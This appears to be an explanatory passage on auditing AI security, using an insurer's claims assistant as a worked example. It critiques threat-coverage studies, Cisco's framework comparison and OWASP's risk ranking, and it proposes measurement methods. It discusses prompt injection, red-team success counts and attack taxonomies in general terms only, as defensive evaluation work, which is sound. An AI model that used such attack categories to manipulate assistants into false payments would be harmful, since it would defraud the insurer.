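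The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committee is weaker, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same date.

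As Stan points out, a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the accord doesn't say when the audit must be finished. The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might agree to leave the biggest risks out of scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does lack these definitions.

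### What an auditor would ask the insurer

The reinsurer, which covers part of the insurer's losses, wants an outside audit against EN 304 223. The auditor first applies the provision on withstanding attacks to automatic payments. The figures here are invented.

| The auditor asks for | A poor answer | An answer the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" | Whatever a claimant sends, the payment service pays at most $500 automatically, once per policy each month, and $10,000 a day in total |
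| The evidence | A policy document that describes the limits | The payment service's settings, proof that the assistant can't change them, and the log of every automatic payment |
| The test record | "We carried out red teaming in May" | 600 attempts on version Claims-4 by testers who knew the defences. Twelve ended in a payment for excluded damage, and none exceeded a limit |
| The remaining risk | "Low" | Up to $30,000 if an attack runs for three days, which the head of claims accepted in writing until a review in June |

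The better claim is narrower and includes the fact that the assistant can be fooled. The test record supports this claim because it includes the 12 failures. An auditor who sees a record with no failures should ask how hard the testers tried.

The auditor then checks whether the limits worked in practice. At 20 automatic payments a day, the log has about 7,300 entries a year, and a short program can compare all of them with the three rules. The program finds nine days in October when the total went above $10,000. A manager had raised the cap to $25,000 after a storm, and nobody lowered it. A three-day attack in that period could have cost $75,000, so the insurer's claim was false for nine days even though its policy document and tests were fine. The insurer can fix this by making every increase expire at midnight.

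The final report should say that the auditor examined payments but not other risks, such as leaks of customers' files. Desai notes that customers can mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

### Security or paperwork?

Critics of compliance argue that companies end up working to satisfy the auditor. For example, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests. A company could answer yes even if its system did badly in them. The paperwork also takes time. If the insurer spends 50 hours rewriting the same results for different standards, it loses time in which it could have run 300 more ten-minute tests.

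Certification does not guarantee security, as a well-known case from ordinary cybersecurity shows. The US retailer Target said it had been certified under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million of its customers' cards.

The best argument for compulsory rules is that companies don't suffer all the harm caused by their poor security. The insurer has a strong reason to cap fraudulent payments, because it would lose the money. It ranked the leak of old voice messages last among its threats, but it counted only its own losses, and most of the harm would fall on the people in the recordings. EN 304 223 requires operators to delete such data securely when they retire a system, however they rank the threat.

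Documentation can also be useful beyond compliance. ETSI recommends recording the web address and date of each piece of public training data so that developers can tell whether a reported poisoning attack affected their datasets.

Outside AI, the UK government reports that organisations with the controls from its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. This is encouraging, but careful organisations are probably more likely to join, so the scheme can't account for the whole difference. No such figures can exist yet for Article 15, because its duties haven't begun to apply.

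On balance, the case for compliance is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders and the auditor tests the control itself. Some newer audits do more of this testing. Desai describes a service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with certification under the AIUC-1 standard for agents, which includes new technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests could still have missed the insurer's nine days in October, but the payment log would have shown them.

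## Judging whether a framework is complete and whether it works

The insurer can pass its audit and still be following a poor framework, because an auditor compares the company with the framework and takes the framework as given. Four questions help in judging the framework itself:

- Does it name the threats that a system faces and give usable guidance on them?
- Would two competent people who apply it to the same system get the same result?
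- Do its priorities match the attacks and failures that actually happen?
- Do the organisations that use it suffer less harm than they otherwise would?

Coverage, consistent classification and harm reduction are largely separate qualities in a framework, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. A catalogue could name every known attack in words so vague that readers would classify the same incident differently. A short list could omit half the known attacks and still prevent most of the damage if it led insurers to cap their payments. Publishers mostly advertise coverage because anyone can count it from documents, while measuring harm would take years of data from many companies.

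### Counting the threats a framework covers

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents share memory, tools and tasks. They wrote the study in March in response to a NIST request for information.

They started from an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They had a generative AI model search it for threats and explain how each one differed from the known risks of a single system without memory. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems then reviewed them, and the team revised or removed the weak ones. The final list has 193 headings in nine categories.

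For each heading, a framework received 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, or 3 for a direct and specific remedy. Nguyen and colleagues define coverage as the share of headings with a score of 2 or 3. The table gives the results for seven frameworks. Some figures in the last column are differences between two of the study's published numbers.

| Framework | Score of 2 or 3 | Score of 3 only |
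|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which includes its agent list | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model and set of defences for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| NIST AI RMF, together with NIST's taxonomy of attacks | 48.7% | 5.2% |
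| Accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office | 40.9% | 0% |

OWASP's 65.3 percent represents 126 of the 193 threats, but only 28 of them have direct guidance. A score of 2 can mean little. The accountability framework, which dates from 2021 and contains no specific technical controls, counts as covering 79 threats because its guidance for agencies includes monitoring their systems and assigning responsibility. ENISA's framework covers half the list, although it has no guidance on prompt injection.

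The last column is therefore more useful to an engineer who needs to know what to do. It also changes the ranking, moving ATLAS up to second place and NIST above ENISA. An earlier comparison, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023), found a similar gap between naming risks and treating them. All 16 risk assessment frameworks it examined considered possible vulnerabilities, but only five specified how to reduce the risks.

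### Problems with the list of threats

A generative model can produce plausible threats much faster than people can check them. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,700 candidate threats would take one person about 142 hours. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the threats are plausible routes of attack and not necessarily confirmed weaknesses in any product. A framework loses as many points for ignoring an unrealistic threat as for ignoring a common attack.

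The list also puts NIST at a disadvantage. The team told the model to leave out risks that NIST had already addressed in its publications, including the AI RMF and the taxonomy of attacks, then scored those two documents against the remaining risks. The 48.7 percent is a fair measure of how much NIST says about threats it hadn't specifically covered, but not of how much of AI security it covers.

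Some headings concern particular products, such as LangChain and AutoGen, two packages for building agents. A framework that deliberately avoids naming products will score badly on these. Every framework scored 1 on the same five headings, and Nguyen and colleagues describe these as the area where new guidance is most urgent. One of the five is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all that no framework could reasonably be expected to address by name.

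OWASP's first place also depends on which threats are on the list. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) compares OWASP's guide with a different set of threats and marks several "Not Covered", including one in which an agent that checks other agents' work confuses messages from agents with different roles.

### A contradiction in the abstract

Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that "No reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category". This can't be true under their definition of coverage. Five frameworks cover more than half of all the headings, so each must cover more than half of the headings in at least one category.

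The category scores confirm this. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 headings about identity and provenance. If a framework covers *k* of *n* headings, its average is highest when all the covered headings score 3 and the rest score 1:

highest possible average = 1 + 2k/n

To reach 2.16 with 19 headings, *k* must be at least 11, which is a majority.

Judging by a chart caption, the abstract was probably meant to say that most frameworks are weak in every category, which is compatible with one framework being fairly strong in several. The caption describes an average of 1.6 across all 16 frameworks as the point where most frameworks give meaningful coverage, and no category reaches it. Memory poisoning has the highest average, at 1.578.

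Even that claim needs care, because you can't tell from an average how many frameworks cover a threat. The average is 1.625 if ten of the 16 frameworks score 2 and six score 1, but also if five score 3 and eleven score 1. In the second case, fewer than a third of the frameworks give any meaningful guidance.

### How dividing the list changes the score

Suppose the insurer compares two frameworks. Framework A has good guidance on prompt injection and on leaks of other customers' claims. Framework B has good guidance on training data poisoning and doctored photographs. Each framework covers two of these four threats.

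If someone divides prompt injection into five threats, according to whether the instruction arrives in a typed message, a policy document, a photograph, a voice message or a tool result, the list has eight entries and framework A covers six of them. If they divided poisoning into five threats instead, framework B would cover more of the list than framework A.

| Threat list | Framework A | Framework B |
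|---|---|---|
| Four broad threats | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Prompt injection divided into five | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Poisoning divided into five | 2 of 8 (25%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Any of these lists, weighted by the insurer's expected losses | 72% | 28% |

Neither framework has changed. The last row uses the insurer's earlier estimates of yearly losses: $110,000 from prompt injection, $60,000 from leaked claims, $48,000 from doctored photographs and $18,000 from poisoning. Splitting a threat into several also splits its expected loss, so a longer list doesn't by itself change the weighted score. The weights are only as accurate as the insurer's guesses, and another company would need its own.

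This also affects the real comparison. In the list by Nguyen and colleagues, data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation have 34 headings each, together 53 percent of the total. Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when given the same input again. Injection has seven headings, or less than 4 percent, although it tops OWASP's ranking of risks. The headings also differ in size, though each counts once. One on tools and plugins contains at least eleven separate threats, while another on hybrid systems contains two.

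### Cisco's comparison with its rivals

In the report that introduced Cisco's framework, Chang and colleagues compare it with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP and the guidelines of AI companies. They rate each on seven dimensions: content safety, AI security, lifecycle scope, agents and tools, multimodality, supply chain, and unified integration. Cisco's framework gets "yes" on all seven. Of the 28 ratings for the other four, three are "yes", 17 are "partial" and eight are "no".

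Cisco chose both the dimensions and the verdicts in its comparison table. Four of its framework's five stated design goals are also dimensions, so the comparison largely tests whether other organisations had the same goals as Cisco. "Unified integration" in particular is close to a description of Cisco's product. The table doesn't define the threshold for a "yes".

Some of the verdicts in Chang and colleagues' table are difficult to justify. NIST's taxonomy gets "partial" for AI security, even though it consists almost entirely of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. OWASP gets "yes", but they criticise it in an appendix for covering only ten risks. They also write in the appendix that OWASP has "limited content safety coverage", while the table entry for content safety is "no".

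Rival frameworks have also changed since December 2025.

| Cisco's verdict | What the rival had in December 2025 | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS on agents and tools: no | 14 agent techniques from a collaboration that autumn | More agent techniques |
| OWASP on agents and tools: partial | A separate list of ten risks from agents, first released that month | Excessive agency rose from sixth to third on the LLM list |
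| OWASP on multimodality: no | No separate entry | Prompt injection now explicitly includes images, audio and video |
| OWASP on content safety: no | An entry on misinformation, in ninth place | The entry rose to seventh |
| NIST taxonomy on agents and tools: partial | Less than a page on agent security | A draft edition with its own index of attacks on agents |

The "no" for ATLAS on agents was wrong when Cisco published it, and "partial" would have been reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues, who cite the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, gave it the highest average score of all 16 frameworks for threats that exploit trust between agents. The "no" for OWASP on multimodality should now be "partial", because one entry covers part of the subject. NIST's "partial" on agents was fair in 2025, and the final text of the new edition may justify a "yes".

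Cisco also gives itself the same "yes" for two subjects that it covers very unequally. Of its 112 subtechniques, 25 (22 percent) are categories of harmful content and nine (8 percent) concern multimodal or sensor input.

Even the total of 112 subtechniques depends on how one entry is counted. The appendix to Chang and colleagues' paper labels 111 entries as subtechniques. It also lists model inversion, an attack that reconstructs information about training data, under the code "AITech-10.2.1", which has a technique's prefix and a subtechnique's number. The stated totals of 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques are correct only if this entry counts as both. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, but it is another reason not to choose a framework by its number of entries.

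### Do the priorities match what happens?

OWASP's earlier lists for LLM applications relied on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. According to Invicti, the practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

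Practitioners' votes and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on the incident data alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection still stayed first, and misinformation rose only two places. The votes and the data were much closer on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

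The published weights aren't enough to reproduce this result. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data, so its average would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

An entry that came second in both rankings would have an average rank of 2 and take first place. Prompt injection could still have won if it led the vote by a wide margin and OWASP combined vote totals instead of ranks, or if the editors used their judgement. To check the ranking, a reader needs the vote totals, the incident counts and the formula.

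OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop the best-known attack, so fewer successful cases reach the databases. This is plausible, but if many incidents are taken as evidence that a risk is serious, and few as evidence that people are working hard against it, the data can never lower the risk's rank. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the tests in which adapted attacks got past most published defences.

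Reporting bias could produce the same low count. Public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in widely used software. If a claimant persuades the insurer's assistant to make one false payment, the insurer may never notice, and it has little reason to publish the case if it does. Suppose victims report 2 percent of 1,000 successful prompt injections in a year and half of 100 cases of improper output handling. The databases would show 20 prompt injections and 50 cases of improper output handling, even though prompt injection was ten times as common.

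The choice of databases also matters. A database of harm caused by AI probably collects many wrong answers that embarrassed somebody, because these are easy to notice and make good news stories, which may partly explain why misinformation ranks high in the data. One incident can also belong under several entries. If an injected instruction makes an assistant reveal a customer's address, a classifier might record only the disclosure.

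OWASP was right to add the incidents, and giving them a quarter of the weight seems sensible for a first attempt. To separate the defence effect from reporting bias, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempted, how many became public and how many systems were exposed. The insurer can gather these figures for its own assistant. If its fraud team finds 30 attempted injections and two false payments in a year, those counts are better evidence of its own risk than a rank on a general list.

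Another way to test priorities is to reconstruct real attacks. *Closing the Chain* (2025) does this for ordinary software, using the well-known supply-chain cases SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. The researchers broke reports of each case into events, matched the events to attack techniques, and matched the techniques to tasks in ten security frameworks. This identifies both the tasks that would have helped and the attack steps that a framework does not address. The frameworks range from six tasks to 73, so simply counting tasks would favor the longest one without testing it against any attack.

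The insurer could do the same with the 25 claimants who described their broken windows in nearly identical words. It would list each step of the fraud and check whether each framework gives advice that would have stopped it. However, three cases, or one, can't represent the attacks that people will try next year.

### What a crosswalk can and can't show

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to related entries in others. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO frameworks, the EU AI Act and ATLAS. An organisation can use it to find controls for a particular risk or to look for risks that its current framework doesn't address.

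The main benefit for the insurer is less repeated work. If the reinsurer asks about one framework and a regulator asks about another, the insurer can look up both sets of controls for prompt injection instead of reading 25 documents, and use the same test results as evidence for both.

A link shows only that two documents deal with related subjects. If OWASP recommends that a person approve every payment and another framework recommends "appropriate oversight", a crosswalk can link them, but only the first is specific enough for the insurer to build. Counting links would therefore repeat the problem with the accountability framework's 40.9 percent. A crosswalk also can't reveal a threat missing from all four source lists, because it would have no row for that threat.

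Invicti notes that the smaller crosswalk in the 2026 LLM list gives the version of each framework. A company should copy those version numbers into its records, or it may later cite a control that has moved or disappeared.

### Would two people reach the same result?

Two assessors are more likely to give the same score when each level of the scale describes something they can observe. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates controls from 0 to 3 and defines each level. For limits on how many requests a user can send, 0 means no limit, 1 means a fixed limit, 2 means a separate limit for each customer organisation, and 3 means a limit that adapts to behaviour.

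Even with a detailed scale, some cases are hard to score. For access control, the top level requires least privilege and multi-factor authentication, which means proving identity in at least two ways. A company that has least privilege but not multi-factor authentication might get a 2 from one assessor and a 3 from another, unless the instructions say that every condition must be met.

Broader criteria can be easier to apply when they come with a written explanation of how to meet them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one for each of its criteria for judging AI companies' safety policies. For example, a company must publish a risk model for every type of risk it considers, with dangerous details removed. An outsider can check whether the company has published these models, but deciding whether it gave priority to the most severe and probable risks takes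 more judgement.

The scale used by Nguyen and colleagues depends heavily on judgement, because "moderate, indirect coverage" has no clear lower limit. In describing the scoring, they don't state how many scorers there were or how often the scorers agreed. Of the 126 headings that OWASP covers, 98 have a score of 2. If a stricter scorer had lowered 25 of those scores to 1, OWASP's coverage would have fallen from 65.3 to 52.3 percent.

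Small differences between frameworks are even less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the Defense Department's toolkit covers the operational phase best, with an average score of 1.651 compared with 1.642 for OWASP. Across the 109 headings for that phase, the totals are 180 points and 179, so a one-point change in a single score could have produced a tie.

Inconsistent codes cause a more basic disagreement. Besides the change to OB-002, several of Cisco's codes have different names in the body and the appendix of the report by Chang and colleagues. AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the body and goal manipulation in the appendix. AITech-7.3 changes from token source manipulation to data source abuse and manipulation. The body also recommends OB-005, "System Manipulation", for work on Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but OB-005 is called "Persistence" in the appendix.

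The comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues and by Cisco evaluate what documents contain, so they can't show how consistently people use those documents. Researchers could measure this in a fairly cheap experiment. They would write 100 short incident descriptions, including accidents, attacks and unclear cases, and ask 20 security analysts to classify them independently. After equal training, half the analysts would use one framework and half another.

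The researchers should correct the results for agreement by chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts decide whether each of the 100 incidents was an attack, and each answers yes 80 times. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 68 incidents by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 80, chance could account for most of that agreement. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

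The framework's publisher could also use the disagreements to find definitions that need rewriting, for example if half the analysts put a doctored photograph under goal hijacking and the other half put it under harmful content.

### Do its users suffer less harm?

Comparing companies that use a framework with companies that don't would be a misleading test of whether it works. Careful companies are more likely to adopt one, as with the British Cyber Essentials scheme. They may also detect more incidents, which would make the framework look harmful.

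A fairer study would recruit similar companies that all want to use the framework, then choose at random which start now and which start a year later. The companies that wait should receive the same budget and staff time for security, to spend however they like. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the 200 hours of extra work rather than from the framework.

The number of companies a study needs depends on what it measures. Suppose 10 percent of companies have a serious AI incident each year and the framework cuts this to 5 percent. The study would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance. That would be expensive, and many companies would hesitate to share their incidents.

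Independent testers could provide an answer sooner. They would spend the same amount of time attacking each company's system and adapt to its defences, without knowing which companies use the framework. Suppose the average attack success rate is 30 percent without the framework and 20 percent with it, and companies typically differ from their group's average by about 20 percentage points. About 63 companies in each group would then be enough to detect the difference. However, the success rate is only a substitute for harm. A framework that leads companies to cap payments could greatly reduce losses without changing the success rate, so the testers should also record how much each successful attack could have cost.

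The researchers would also have to count the framework's drawbacks, including staff hours, delays and refusals of honest customers. They should publish results even for frameworks that make no difference.

A single insurer can't run this study, but it can keep a list of every change a framework led it to make. For each change, its testers can attack the assistant before and after, and the fraud team can estimate the losses avoided. If the insurer has spent 50 hours on a framework and the list is still empty after a year, it should spend its time on something else.
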